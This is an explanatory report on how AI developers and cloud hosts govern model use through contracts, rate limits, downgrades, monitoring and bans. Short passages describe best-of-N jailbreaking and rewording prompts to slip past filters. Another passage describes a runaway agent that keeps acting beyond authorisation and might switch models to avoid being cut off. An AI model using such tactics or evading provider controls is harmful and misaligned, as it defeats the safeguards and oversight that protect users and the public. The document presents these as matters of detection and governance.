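# How AI and cloud providers govern AI use through rate limits, account bans and usage rules

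## Who can cut off access to an AI model, and on what authority

Most people who use an advanced AI model don't have a copy of it. The model runs on computers in a data centre, and the user's software sends it requests through an interface called an API. Whoever runs those computers, or controls the route to them, can cut off access. Model developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train the models. Cloud hosts such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computers and serve other firms' models from them. A provider is any company that controls access to a hosted model, and providers decide who may use AI, how much and for what.

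Providers have four main tools for controlling access. A rate limit caps the number of requests a customer can send, or tokens they can use, in a given time. Tokens are the units of text, each roughly a short word or part of one, in which providers measure and bill use. A downgrade leaves the account open but gives the customer a weaker model or a restricted response. Identity verification checks who a customer is before granting or continuing access. A ban closes an account or revokes its keys, the secret codes that identify a customer's software, and a suspension does so temporarily.

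These tools do not reach open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* compared the rules of 30 developers using data from 2023 and 2024, and 12 of them released their main models this way. Some of these developers forbid certain uses in the licence, but nobody had tested such clauses in court and few people were paid to enforce them.

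### From the user to the model

Every company that helps handle a request to an AI model can cut off access. Suppose a paralegal asks a document tool to summarise a lease. The tool's maker has no model of its own, so its software sends the lease to an access intermediary, a business that gives third parties direct access to models. The intermediary then sends the lease to a model running on a cloud host's machines. Many requests involve fewer companies. Someone typing into ChatGPT, for example, deals only with OpenAI.

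The paralegal's own employer may be the closest party that can cut off her access. If the firm has a business workspace in ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) allow the firm's administrators to suspend her access. The maker of the document tool can also close her account, and its contract with OpenAI gives it a reason to do so if she breaks the rules. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement makes the business customer, here the toolmaker, responsible for everything its end users do. OpenAI may ask the customer to suspend an end user, and may step in itself if the customer does not act promptly.

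Intermediaries between customers and developers can also refuse a customer, slow the traffic or pass a request to a different model, and they can do the last without telling anyone. The best known is OpenRouter, which offers more than 300 models through a single interface and takes 5.5% of what customers pay in, according to Huxiu's Chinese-language article *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026). Mills (2026) argues in *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* that routing turns models into interchangeable commodities. Huxiu cites an audit of unofficial resellers in which performance fell as much as 47% below that of the official API and 46% of model identity checks failed. Customers of such resellers may therefore get a worse service even when the developer has not restricted them.

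Intermediaries also make it hard for a developer to block one user without blocking others. They commonly send many customers' requests under one shared key, so the developer sees a single caller and can stop one person's misuse only by cutting off everyone who uses that key. To address this, OpenAI offers an optional safety identifier, a stable code that an application attaches to each end user's requests. The company advises customers to create the code by scrambling the user's email address or user number, so that OpenAI can tell users apart without learning who they are. According to OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, the identifier makes it less likely that one user's misuse will disrupt access for a whole organisation.

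Cloud hosts' rules are harder to see. Slashdot's *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models completed that set when they arrived on Google Cloud in October 2026, some months after Microsoft's exclusive licence ended. A host has one contract with the customer and another with the developer. Contracts between developers and hosts often restrict use, Klyman noted, but it is unclear how far they alter the developer's published policy.

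Developers also depend on suppliers. ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, an entry in a database that tracks companies' terms, reproduces a clause from Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025. The clause allows Anthropic to suspend customers if a vendor cuts off a service that Anthropic needs to reach them, and Anthropic accepts no liability for their losses. The paralegal could therefore lose her tool because of a dispute between two companies she has never dealt with.

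Finally, the developer can train the model to decline a request, in which case the user loses only that answer, or it can act against the account. *Safety checks*, a guide OpenAI wrote for customers when it introduced GPT-5, describes a series of escalating measures. OpenAI may first withhold an answer while it runs extra checks, and if the request fails them, no text appears. Where OpenAI is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the safety identifier behind the request from its models. If an organisation's traffic repeatedly scores as high-risk, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the whole organisation loses access to the model.

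The process starts with identity checks. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, Forrester expected OpenAI to ask developers for a government photo ID from a permitted country and proof that they belong to the organisation they claim. Its guesses at the motive included blocking malicious developers, enforcing rate limits and preventing intellectual property theft.

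### Authority by contract

A provider's authority to cut off access comes from the contract that the customer accepts on signing up, so it needs no statute. The list of forbidden and restricted uses, known as a usage policy or acceptable-use policy, is often a separate document that becomes binding because the contract refers to it. OpenAI's *Business terms* include such a reference. Anthropic's *K12 terms*, its contract for schools, refer to both its usage policy and its policy on supported countries and regions. A customer who breaks a policy included this way is in breach of contract.

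OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) contains the broadest statement of the power to cut off access. The company reserves "all rights to withhold access" if it reasonably believes that it must do so to protect its service, its users or anyone else. OpenAI makes this judgment itself, but it offers an appeal to users who think it has made a mistake.

OpenAI's services agreement gives business customers firmer terms. OpenAI may limit or suspend a customer on three grounds: the law requires it, the customer has violated the agreement or OpenAI's policies, or there is a security emergency. OpenAI promises to make reasonable efforts to give notice and to restore access promptly once the customer has fixed the problem, though it may act without notice where necessary. To end the contract for a breach, it must notify the customer in writing and allow thirty days to fix the breach. These terms do constrain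 OpenAI, but less than they appear to, because OpenAI can rewrite the policies that the second ground refers to, and a suspension takes effect long before thirty days have passed.

A customer who thinks the suspension was wrongful has agreed to try to settle the dispute informally and then take it to binding arbitration. With some exceptions, such as gross negligence, OpenAI's total liability is limited to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and the customer cannot recover lost profits. A small company whose product runs on the API could easily lose more than that in a week without access. People who publish GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT, have even less protection because OpenAI may remove one "at any time for any reason without notice".

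Contracts can loosen the rules as well as tighten them. OpenAI grants selected partners exceptions to its usage policies case by case, and its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) confirmed that express permissions in existing agreements still applied after the revision. Klyman had already pointed out that a weapons manufacturer might negotiate terms that the public policy appears to rule out. Regulators and the public, who see only the policy, would then be misled about where the models are in use.

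### From reviewing applications to approving intermediaries

The changelog at the end of OpenAI's usage policies shows that the company has changed where it exercises control since 2021. At first it vetted what developers built. Its "use case guidelines" covered specific products. In February 2021 OpenAI clarified that developers could not build tools that generated tweets or Instagram posts, and in March it added detailed requirements for individual use cases. A year later it reorganised the rules around "App Review".

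From 25 October 2022, developers who submitted an application to OpenAI no longer had to wait for approval, provided that they complied with its policies. On 9 November, three weeks before ChatGPT came out, OpenAI stopped requiring them to register applications at all and said it would monitor for violations both automatically and manually. In February 2023 it merged its rules on use cases and on content into one set of policies, and in October 2025 it applied a single set to all its products.

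Monitoring after the fact scales far better than reading applications one by one, and it let developers launch without asking for approval. But when a provider wrongly bans a customer under this later system, a product that people already rely on stops working, whereas a wrongly refused application to OpenAI in 2021 kept a product from launching.

On 21 October 2026 OpenAI published a policy revision, in force from 20 November, that brought back prior approval, this time for anyone who runs a "model-access intermediary platform" or another service that lets third parties reach its models directly. The revision also set approval requirements for national-security and law-enforcement uses. Makers of ordinary applications do not need approval merely because they build features on an OpenAI model, although the remaining policies still bind them. The older services agreement had left it unclear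 whether customers could run routers, since it forbade them to resell accounts or trade API keys but allowed them to build applications for their own users.

The policy contains little on the subject beyond the approval requirement, and the duties that follow approval come from OpenAI's announcement. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026), intermediaries must apply protections that meet OpenAI's standards, examine suspected misuse and align their enforcement. Huxiu takes aligned enforcement to mean that a user banned by one intermediary is not allowed to use another. If that reading is right, a single ban would exclude a person from much of the market. According to Huxiu, OpenAI has also said that enforcement should be proportionate and based on documented conduct, and that it will reconsider a restriction once the behaviour that led to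 it has changed. OpenAI has not explained the procedure for doing so.

Many unofficial resellers undercut official prices by using pools of accounts that they have registered in bulk, split among several users or obtained from thieves. Huxiu puts their prices at 5% to 30% of the official rate. Other resellers seek customers who prefer not to identify themselves. The crypto entrepreneur Justin Sun launched a service called b.ai in May 2026, with blockchain login and anonymous payment, and it had passed two million users by early July. b.ai would probably struggle to investigate violations by people it cannot identify. Huxiu thinks OpenAI chose to license the resale trade rather than try to shut it down because approved intermediaries will do part of its policing and bring in customers it would struggle to serve directly. Some of this is guesswork, as Huxiu partly acknowledges. It also predicts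 that approval will protect large, compliant firms such as OpenRouter from smaller rivals, which seems likely.

Anthropic's revised usage policy, in force from 12 November 2026, clarifies which people and businesses fall under Claude's regional restrictions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026).

### A governance layer outside the law

"Governance layer" here means the company rules, and the technical means of enforcing them, that now stand between the law and what people do with AI. A provider becomes a private regulator when its rules and refusals of service constrain a whole field of activity as a public regulator's would. One company's rule may not have that effect. Klyman compared policies and found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Midjourney prohibited political campaigning while Google and Meta did not, so a campaign that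 one provider turned away could go to another. If every leading developer had adopted the same clause, together they would have banned AI-assisted campaigning without any vote on it.

Law works differently. A legislature debates a statute in public and answers to voters, whereas OpenAI published its rule on intermediaries thirty days before enforcing it. Courts hear both sides before most penalties and give their reasons. A provider investigates, decides and enforces the decision itself, so the customer's next request fails immediately and any argument comes afterwards. Providers also have commercial interests to protect. The OpenAI policy that forbids violence and fraud also forbids customers to use its models' outputs to train substitutes for them, a practice known as distillation. OpenAI says this training can copy a model's capabilities without its safeguards, but the rule also holds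 back competitors.

Governments have mostly let providers decide how to enforce their usage policies. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose these policies to regulators and to firms that build on the models, but Klyman found nothing in the Act, or in the voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies, that requires companies to enforce them. China's 2023 interim rules go further and require providers to act against illegal use, by limiting or ending service if necessary.

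How far anyone should rely on such a system depends on whether its decisions are accurate, whether customers cut off by mistake can regain access, who else influences the decisions, and whether bans reduce misuse. Outsiders have had little information with which to judge the first two. In the 2023 survey that Klyman draws on, only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only two gave users any justification for enforcement decisions. A government or supplier can also pressure a provider without being a party to the customer's contract. Bans may not reduce misuse if the people behind it open new accounts, switch to another provider or download open-weight models.

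The same controls could in principle stop a runaway agent. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks through a series of actions with little human direction, and a runaway agent is one that keeps acting outside what its operator or provider authorised, whether or not any human wants it to. If the agent runs on a hosted model, the provider can refuse its next request, but this will stop the agent only if the provider notices in time and can tell which requests are the agent's, and if the agent can't switch to another model.

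## How rate limits, spending caps and downgrades constrain use

Every customer of a hosted model has a rate limit, including those who never break a rule. When a customer's software exceeds the limit, the provider keeps the account open but rejects the next request with error code 429, the web's standard code for too many requests. The provider usually also states how many seconds to wait.

### Limits on the API

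Providers apply several limits at once, and a customer who reaches any one of them can't send more requests until it resets. OpenAI's *Rate limits*, a guide for developers, lists limits on requests per minute and per day, tokens per minute and per day, and images per minute. A customer allowed 20 requests a minute who sends 20 short ones has to wait, even if they contained few tokens. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists per-minute limits on requests, input tokens (the text a customer sends) and output tokens (the text the model writes).

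How a provider counts tokens affects how much a customer can do within a rate limit. Anthropic doesn't count input that it reads from a cache, a store of text from earlier requests, so an organisation with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute can send 10 million if 80% of them come from the cache. OpenAI counts the larger of its estimate of the request's length and the maximum reply length that the customer has set. A developer who sets a high maximum therefore uses up allowance on text that the model never writes, whereas at Anthropic the maximum doesn't count towards the limit.

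Both companies apply their limits to a whole organisation, so one badly written script can use up the limit for everyone. Anthropic lets administrators guard against this by giving each workspace its own lower limit.

Customers with a longer record or a bigger budget get higher limits. The table gives the standard limits for OpenAI's Astra models and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in late November 2026.

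| Tier | Monthly spending cap | Requests per minute | Tokens per minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Build | $500 | 5,000 | 1,000,000 |
| OpenAI Launch | $5,000 | 10,000 | 4,000,000 |
| OpenAI Grow | $200,000 | 15,000 | 40,000,000 |
| Anthropic Start | $500 | 4,000 | 500,000 input, 100,000 output |
| Anthropic Build | $1,000 | 10,000 | 1,500,000 input, 300,000 output |
| Anthropic Scale | $200,000 | 13,000 | 4,000,000 input, 800,000 output |

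OpenAI automatically moves a customer up a tier when its total credit purchases reach $5, $100 and $500. An earlier scheme, which ScriptByAI reproduces, had five paid tiers with waiting periods, and the top tier required $1,000 and at least 30 days since the first payment. The current guide lists no waiting periods, so a new customer can apparently reach the top tier as soon as it buys $500 of credit.

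Anthropic assigns tiers by usage history and account standing and publishes no purchase thresholds. It may start new organisations in an Evaluation tier with lower limits, which it says helps prevent fraud and abuse. Customers can request a higher tier. Buying through a cloud provider doesn't necessarily avoid Anthropic's limits. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says Anthropic sets the rate limits for Claude Platform on AWS.

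Spending caps work over a longer period than rate limits. When an organisation reaches its monthly cap, Anthropic pauses its access until the first day of the next month unless the organisation obtains a higher limit. A company that reaches the cap on the tenth could be without service for three weeks. Anthropic returns error code 429, as it does for rate limits, but gives no waiting time, and software that retries automatically will keep failing.

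For a small customer that runs continuously, the spending cap is much tighter than the rate limit. A Start customer that sent Fable 5.2 its full 500,000 input tokens every minute would send 21.6 billion in a 30-day month. That would stay within the $500 cap only if a million tokens cost about two cents, far below what developers charge for their leading models.

Developers also limit how fast traffic can grow. Once a customer is sending a million input tokens a minute, OpenAI advises increasing traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. A customer who increases it faster may get an error even while within its published limits. At that pace, going from 1 million to the Grow tier's 40 million tokens a minute takes about two and a half hours. Anthropic has a similar "acceleration" limit but gives no figure for it. It also describes all its limits as maximums, not guaranteed amounts.

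### The token bucket

Anthropic enforces its API rate limits with the token bucket algorithm. The bucket holds permits, which the algorithm calls "tokens". For a limit on text, each permit covers one token of text. The bucket has a fixed capacity and refills at a steady rate of *r* permits per minute. If it held *b* permits when the system last checked, *t* minutes ago, it now holds *b* + *rt*, or its full capacity if that is smaller.

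When a request arrives, the system checks whether the bucket holds enough permits for a request of that size. If it does, the system removes them and lets the request through. Otherwise it rejects the request, and the customer has to wait for the bucket to refill. Morph (2026), a software vendor, notes that a customer can therefore briefly exceed its sustained rate after a period of low use, and that capacity returns every second instead of all at once at the start of each minute.

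Suppose an account's bucket holds 200,000 tokens and refills at 100,000 a minute, and a company runs ten agents on it that each use 40,000 tokens a minute. Together the agents use 400,000 tokens a minute, so the bucket loses 300,000 a minute and a full bucket empties in 40 seconds. After that, the account can sustain 100,000 tokens a minute, enough for two and a half agents.

In practice, all ten agents would probably run intermittently, each completing about a quarter of its work and receiving errors the rest of the time. A developer who tested the system for only half a minute would see no errors and might conclude that the account could support ten agents. If the company stopped all ten, the bucket would be full again in two minutes.

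Real buckets can allow smaller bursts. According to Morph, Anthropic's buckets hold one minute's worth of the limit, and at the same refill rate a bucket of 100,000 would be empty in 20 seconds. Anthropic also warns that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second, which leaves almost no room for a burst.

OpenAI counts failed requests towards its per-minute limit, so software that retries immediately after an error uses up more of that limit. The company recommends waiting longer after each failure and adding a small random delay, so that many programs don't retry at the same moment. Rate limits slow agents down whatever they are doing, so they could also slow one that has gone wrong.

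### Rationing, pricing and safety

A provider may limit use because it has too few computers, because it wants heavy users to pay more, or because it worries about what someone could do with more access. A single limit can serve all three purposes. OpenAI says its API limits protect against abuse, keep access fair and help it manage the load on its machines. Anthropic cites misuse and capacity as reasons for its limits. Neither company lists revenue, although OpenAI raises its limits as customers spend more.

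How a limit changes is a clue to its purpose. Limits that ration computing should loosen when machines are idle and tighten when demand rises. Limits that support a pricing scheme should disappear when the customer pays more, whatever the load. Limits meant for safety should depend on who the customer is or what they are doing, and neither payment alone nor spare capacity should lift them.

Subscription plans in 2026 give fairly clear examples of rationing. For two weeks in March, Anthropic doubled its limits outside peak weekday hours, according to PYMNTS's *Claude Users Hit a New Reality of AI Rationing*. After releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI dropped the five-hour limits on Codex, its coding agent, and ChatGPT Work, its agent for office tasks. It restored them for the $20 Plus plan on 25 August. The explanation reported in Gangwar's *Bad news* (2026) was that this would help OpenAI manage its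 computing capacity and keep weekly allowances generous. Subscribers to the more expensive Pro plans were exempt, so the limit depended partly on price.

In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan while it added capacity, as Osmonbekov reported in *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* (2026). The capacity shortage was probably real, because a company that only wanted more money from heavy users would be unlikely to turn them away.

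OpenAI's next change looked more like pricing. On 29 September it announced that it would halve the usage included in the $200 plan from 30 October, and it launched a $500 plan, according to *'A new renaissance of creativity'* (Constantin, 2026). After subscribers objected, OpenAI instead doubled the limits on all its Pro plans on the day the cut was due, according to *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits* (McNeal, 2026). New computers may have come online by then, or capacity may never have required the cut. It is also unclear how much the $200 subscribers gained, because if OpenAI doubled the halved allowance, they only got their original allowance back. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* says that some new subscriptions come with a lower allowance than older ones, so two people on the same plan may get different amounts.

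#### Closing the ways around subscription limits

A flat-price subscription becomes expensive for the provider when the subscriber automates their use. In July 2025 Anthropic introduced weekly limits aimed at people who ran its coding agent, Claude Code, continuously in the background. It expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. Some developers also used third-party tools that posed as Claude Code to run automated sessions on a consumer subscription instead of paying for each token through the API.

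PYMNTS, citing VentureBeat, reported that Anthropic blocked these tools, leaving heavy users with the API or Claude Code itself. David Heinemeier Hansson, the creator of the web framework Ruby on Rails, called the move "very customer hostile". Other developers pointed out that Anthropic could have closed the users' accounts or charged them full API rates. Pricing seems to have been the main motive, since the API would run the same automated sessions for anyone who paid by the token, though the block also reduced the load on Anthropic's computers.

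OpenAI had a similar problem with people who bought several cheap accounts and switched to the next when one ran out. Reports emerged in early November 2026 that it had limited the number of paid accounts on a single device. Anyone over the limit sees a "Device limit reached" message or is cut off mid-session, even if they have already paid, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *ChatGPT要和Codex抢额度了！奥特曼一声令下，12月Token全部合池* (2026). Signing out of one account doesn't make room for another. The limit covers the Go, Plus and Pro plans but not free accounts or the Business, Enterprise and Edu plans.

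A second limit applies to the number of paid subscriptions on one payment card, according to *ChatGPT-Gerätelimits* (2026), an analysis by the German IT consultancy ctsd. OpenAI publishes neither threshold. ctsd warned that an agency with several accounts on one company card could have some staff locked out without notice. It also argued that although OpenAI cited abuse, its real aim was to move customers onto more expensive plans.

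The exemptions support that argument, because someone who wanted disposable accounts for misuse would probably start with free ones. But resellers also pool paid subscriptions, and a device limit makes that harder. OpenAI was already acting against resellers in August, when IT之家's *OpenAI 回应 Codex 使用限制* (2026) reported that reselling or sharing a subscription through the tool sub2api triggers the company's risk controls.

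#### Why outsiders often cannot tell

Some limits do look like safety measures. Anthropic's Evaluation tier restricts new organisations because the company doesn't know them yet. 新智元 reported that at the end of October 2026 Anthropic removed the five-hour limit for verified subscribers to its Ultra plan but kept the weekly total the same. The verification requirement suggests that the five-hour limit had helped curb account sharing and resale. But subscribers also had to pay $200 a month for Ultra, and limiting short bursts of use reduces the load on busy machines too.

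Rate limits imposed for safety work only against misuse that needs many requests, such as spam, flooding a service, or distillation, because almost any limit still allows a single dangerous question.

To tell the purposes apart with confidence, an outsider would need to know how busy the provider's machines were, what each request cost to serve and which accounts had stricter limits. Providers publish little of this, and subscribers often can't even check how much of their allowance they have used. In November 2026 OpenAI said it had been undercounting the usage from some requests to GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and it corrected the meter. *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over* (Barlow, 2026) reported that subscribers could then reach their limits up to 40% faster at the same price. At worst, an allowance that had covered fourteen equal tasks would cover ten. OpenAI's email to users contained no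 figures, according to *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box* (Gupta, 2026). A subscriber who ran out early had no good way to tell whether the cause was the correction, a harder task or an unannounced cut.

Combining allowances makes limits even harder to check. From December 2026, ChatGPT, Work and Codex share one allowance on the Plus, Pro and Business plans, which OpenAI measures in tokens instead of messages (Keverenge, 2026, *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users*). Ordinary "Instant" chat is exempt. OpenAI has promised that most people won't run out more often than before, 新智元 reported, but the company had not published the size of the allowance or how quickly different models would use it up. By contrast, Google once gave subscribers to its $250 plan 500 prompts a day with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a limit they could check by counting.

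### The Fable 5 downgrade

A downgrade can be harder to notice than any of these limits. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first generally available model in its most capable class, Mythos. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, Anthropic disclosed in the model's 319-page system card, a document describing its risks and safeguards, that Fable 5 would silently downgrade some requests related to advanced AI development. A researcher using Fable 5 to build an AI system could get answers from a weaker model without knowing it.

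AI researchers and other users objected within a day, and some complained that the downgrades would slow AI development. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, thought Anthropic had restricted the wrong people. He argued that if the aim was to slow self-improving AI, the company with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else kept access. Telling users about downgrades would not address his objection.

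On 10 June Anthropic promised to make the safeguard visible. From that week, users would see every time a flagged request fell back to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and API customers would get a refusal with a reason. A spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez, "We made the wrong tradeoff," and apologised.

Anthropic kept the restriction itself and defended it on two grounds. Its terms of service forbid customers to use its models to create competing AI systems, a rule that also raises the question of how a provider should treat its rivals. It also cited national security, saying that the United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that gets the most out of them, and that it did not want Claude to help adversaries catch up, for example by optimising their chips. The company said the vast majority of coding and machine-learning work was unaffected. Because the same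 safeguard served both purposes, a user whose request went to a weaker model could not have known which reason applied.

Users could learn from the system card that downgrades would happen, but not whether their own requests had been downgraded. Someone who receives a refusal knows which request failed and when, and can include both in a complaint. A user whose request is silently sent to a weaker model still gets an answer. If the answer is poor, the user will probably blame the prompt or conclude, perhaps even in published research, that the new model is not as good as its maker claims.

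Proving a silent downgrade takes a lot of work. If the stronger model solves 60% of a researcher's problems and the weaker one solves 45%, the researcher would need about 170 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would also need some answers they knew came from the stronger model. General test questions wouldn't help, because the safeguard might apply only to the researcher's real work.

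The provider also loses information. Any automated filter will flag some harmless requests, and complaints are one of the main ways to find these errors. Users who don't know that a filter has affected them don't complain, so the filter can appear more accurate than it is.

A serious argument for keeping such a safeguard secret is that people with bad intentions can learn from visible refusals exactly which requests the filter catches, then reword a request until it gets through. A silent downgrade gives them less information and may waste their time on poor answers. But secrecy also misleads every legitimate user whom the filter flags by mistake. In this case the affected users were mostly doing AI research, which is legal and common, so there could have been many such mistakes.

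OpenAI makes a more useful promise to ChatGPT Pro users whose accounts it temporarily restricts. It says it will notify them, invites them to contact support if they think it has made a mistake, and says it will restore access if it finds no violation. In its June statement, as quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, Anthropic promised to notify users and, on the API, to give a reason, but did not mention any way to have a flagged request reviewed.

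## How providers detect violations and ban accounts

Rate limits apply to every customer automatically, but a provider bans a customer only after finding or suspecting a violation of its rules. Software does most of the searching, checking requests as they arrive and then looking for patterns across many requests and accounts. Human reviewers examine some of what it flags. The provider may then warn the customer, restrict or close the account, or report the activity to the authorities.

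### What the rules forbid

The version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* in force since 12 November 2026 prohibits all customers from using Claude to design weapons, write malware, break into computer systems without the owner's permission, sexualise children, commit fraud, track people without their consent or have erotic chats.

The policy allows other uses with conditions. An insurer that uses Claude to decide claims must have a qualified person review each recommendation and must tell claimants that AI was involved, although it can generally pay a claim in full without the review. The November version added conditions for machines that Claude controls without human approval. If a robot arm could injure someone nearby, a qualified person must be able to stop it at any time, and the limits on its speed and force can't depend on Claude.

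Some of these rules are much easier to enforce than others. Malware is visible in the text the model writes, but an insurer's review of a claim takes place outside Anthropic's systems, so Anthropic would probably not learn that the review had been skipped unless someone complained.

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced the new version on 8 October and described most of the changes as clarifications. The company had found state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites, and it gathered its rules on such campaigns into one section. That section also forbids networks of supposedly independent websites that exist to influence the answers of search engines and AI systems. Anthropic also loosened some rules. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reported that political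 campaigns no longer face a blanket ban on personalised vote targeting and that journalism is no longer on the list of high-risk uses.

The most unusual addition to Anthropic's usage policy forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models", whereas such policies normally protect people. Anthropic intends the rule for extreme cases of repeated cruelty with no discernible purpose, according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026). The rule exempts ordinary frustration, pushback, dark fiction and model testing.

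*Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (Sood, 2026) described Claude's ability to end abusive conversations as the main way of enforcing the rule against such abuse. The rule doesn't explicitly mention bans, but the policy allows Anthropic to terminate access over any suspected violation. A user's purpose will be hard to judge, because a researcher testing how Claude responds to insults and a person who enjoys insulting it could type the same words.

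### From a flagged request to a ban

The first check is usually a classifier. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes it as an algorithm that processes the customer's input and the model's output, then assigns a type of harm and a level of confidence. Classifiers are fast enough to block an answer before the user sees it, but they analyze only the text. AWS acknowledges on its public-sector blog that safety filters can't distinguish malicious intent from legitimate need. For example, a police analyst reading threats and a hospital processing notes from a suicidal patient both have legitimate reasons to send text that looks alarming.

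Even an accurate classifier will produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 breaks the rules, and a classifier catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. In a million requests, it would catch 99 of the 100 violations but also flag about 1,000 harmless requests, so fewer than one flag in ten would be correct. A provider could reasonably block every flagged request, but banning everyone who sent one would be a mistake. Anthropic tells users that a blocked request does not by itself indicate a violation.

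Known images of child sexual abuse are an exception, since software can recognise them with much less doubt. The software computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, for each uploaded file and compares it with the hashes of images investigators have already identified. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026 to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such material. Hash matching produced 12,614 of them, and a classifier that looks for previously unknown images produced 2,018.

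#### Patterns and linked accounts

Some misuse can't be detected from any single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. If each variation had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 300 would succeed about 95% of the time. A classifier that checks one prompt at a time would miss whichever variation got through, while a system that compares prompts would detect the repeated request. Extortion and espionage campaigns can also consist of tasks that look harmless separately.

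A provider has to keep the text for a while to find these patterns. Anthropic therefore requires 30 days of retention for its most capable models, which it calls covered models, beginning with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Business customers who had arranged for Anthropic not to keep their text had to accept this or keep using older models, until Anthropic offered some of them a temporary exemption.

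Providers also look for accounts that belong to the same people. OpenAI's limits on devices and payment cards imply that it can link accounts by device and by card. Behaviour provides other clues. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a small group of accounts that drafted emails from a supposed Hong Kong consultancy to American officials and policy analysts. The users wrote in simplified Chinese characters, which are typical of the mainland, while Hong Kong normally uses traditional ones. They were active mostly during mainland business hours and connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. OpenAI concluded that they were probably in mainland China and banned their accounts.

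Many law-abiding people also write simplified Chinese, work those hours and use a VPN. These signals helped OpenAI work out who the users were, but the evidence of wrongdoing came from their requests, which included questions about federal buildings and face-swapping software. In another case, OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer that together ran a romance scam against Indonesian men, apparently from Cambodia. These requests were clearer evidence, because the scammers had asked ChatGPT for daily reports on how much money they could take from each victim, and one user seeking tax advice had given their occupation as "scammer".

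#### Human review and the decision

Human reviewers can weigh context that a classifier misses, but customers often don't want a provider's staff to read their work. Anthropic says its staff cannot, by default, read the conversations of business customers whose data it must now retain. A small group of approved reviewers can open these conversations through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and the system records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

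Most bans probably never reach these reviewers. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, about 63,000 a day, which is far too many for a small team to review. Many were presumably created in bulk, and software can identify such accounts from how they were registered, without anyone reading a conversation.

Anthropic can respond to a violation by warning the customer, slowing or limiting their use, suspending them or closing the account. It has also lowered the standard of proof in its policy. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* (2026) preserves a version from the spring that allowed Anthropic to act if it learned that a customer had violated the rules. The current version allows it to act if it suspects a violation. Anthropic may only have wanted the text to match its existing practice, since automated systems estimate probabilities, but a customer who objects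 that the company has proved nothing now has a weaker case under the policy.

Providers report some cases to the authorities. Anthropic says it will report child sexual abuse material and cases where a child may be at imminent risk. It has more discretion over other matters. The blogger ypyl writes in *Anthropic Introduces ID Verification for Personal Claude Accounts* that the July 2026 privacy terms let Anthropic share consumers' personal information and conversations with law enforcement on a "good faith belief", where it previously required a subpoena.

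### What developers and cloud hosts can see

A developer that sells access to its model directly can see what customers send, what the model writes, and how each account pays and behaves. A cloud host that only rents out computers sees mainly bills and traffic. If a customer runs an open-weight model on rented machines, the host can tell that the machines are busy but normally can't see what the model writes, and the model's developer sees none of this activity.

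A host that serves models itself has a view of their use much closer to the developer's. Amazon does this through Bedrock, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes monitoring that enforces both AWS's rules and those of the companies whose models it offers. The amount of traffic AWS keeps depends on the model. For most OpenAI models, it keeps only traffic flagged by a classifier, for up to 30 days. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and AWS staff may review what the classifiers flag. OpenAI's open-weight models, such as gpt-oss-120b, are exempt from this retention.

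AWS does not share the retained text with the developers. This protects customers who chose Amazon partly to keep their data away from an AI company, but it also means that if a group runs part of a fraud through Anthropic's own API and part through Bedrock, neither company has the full record. Each may see only a few ambiguous requests.

The other large clouds have similar arrangements. On Google Cloud, according to Anthropic, customers must turn on retention before they can use a covered model, and the text stays with Google. On Microsoft's Azure, retention applies to a whole subscription, the unit Azure uses to group and bill a customer's services, so a company that has arranged for nothing to be kept needs a separate subscription for these models.

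#### Zero-retention exemptions

Under zero data retention, a provider does not store a customer's text after processing the request. Banks, hospitals and law firms often ask for this because they must keep their own clients' information confidential. On Bedrock, eligible customers can request it for OpenAI's models. For Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS grants it until 31 December 2026 to customers who qualify for a new Anthropic programme.

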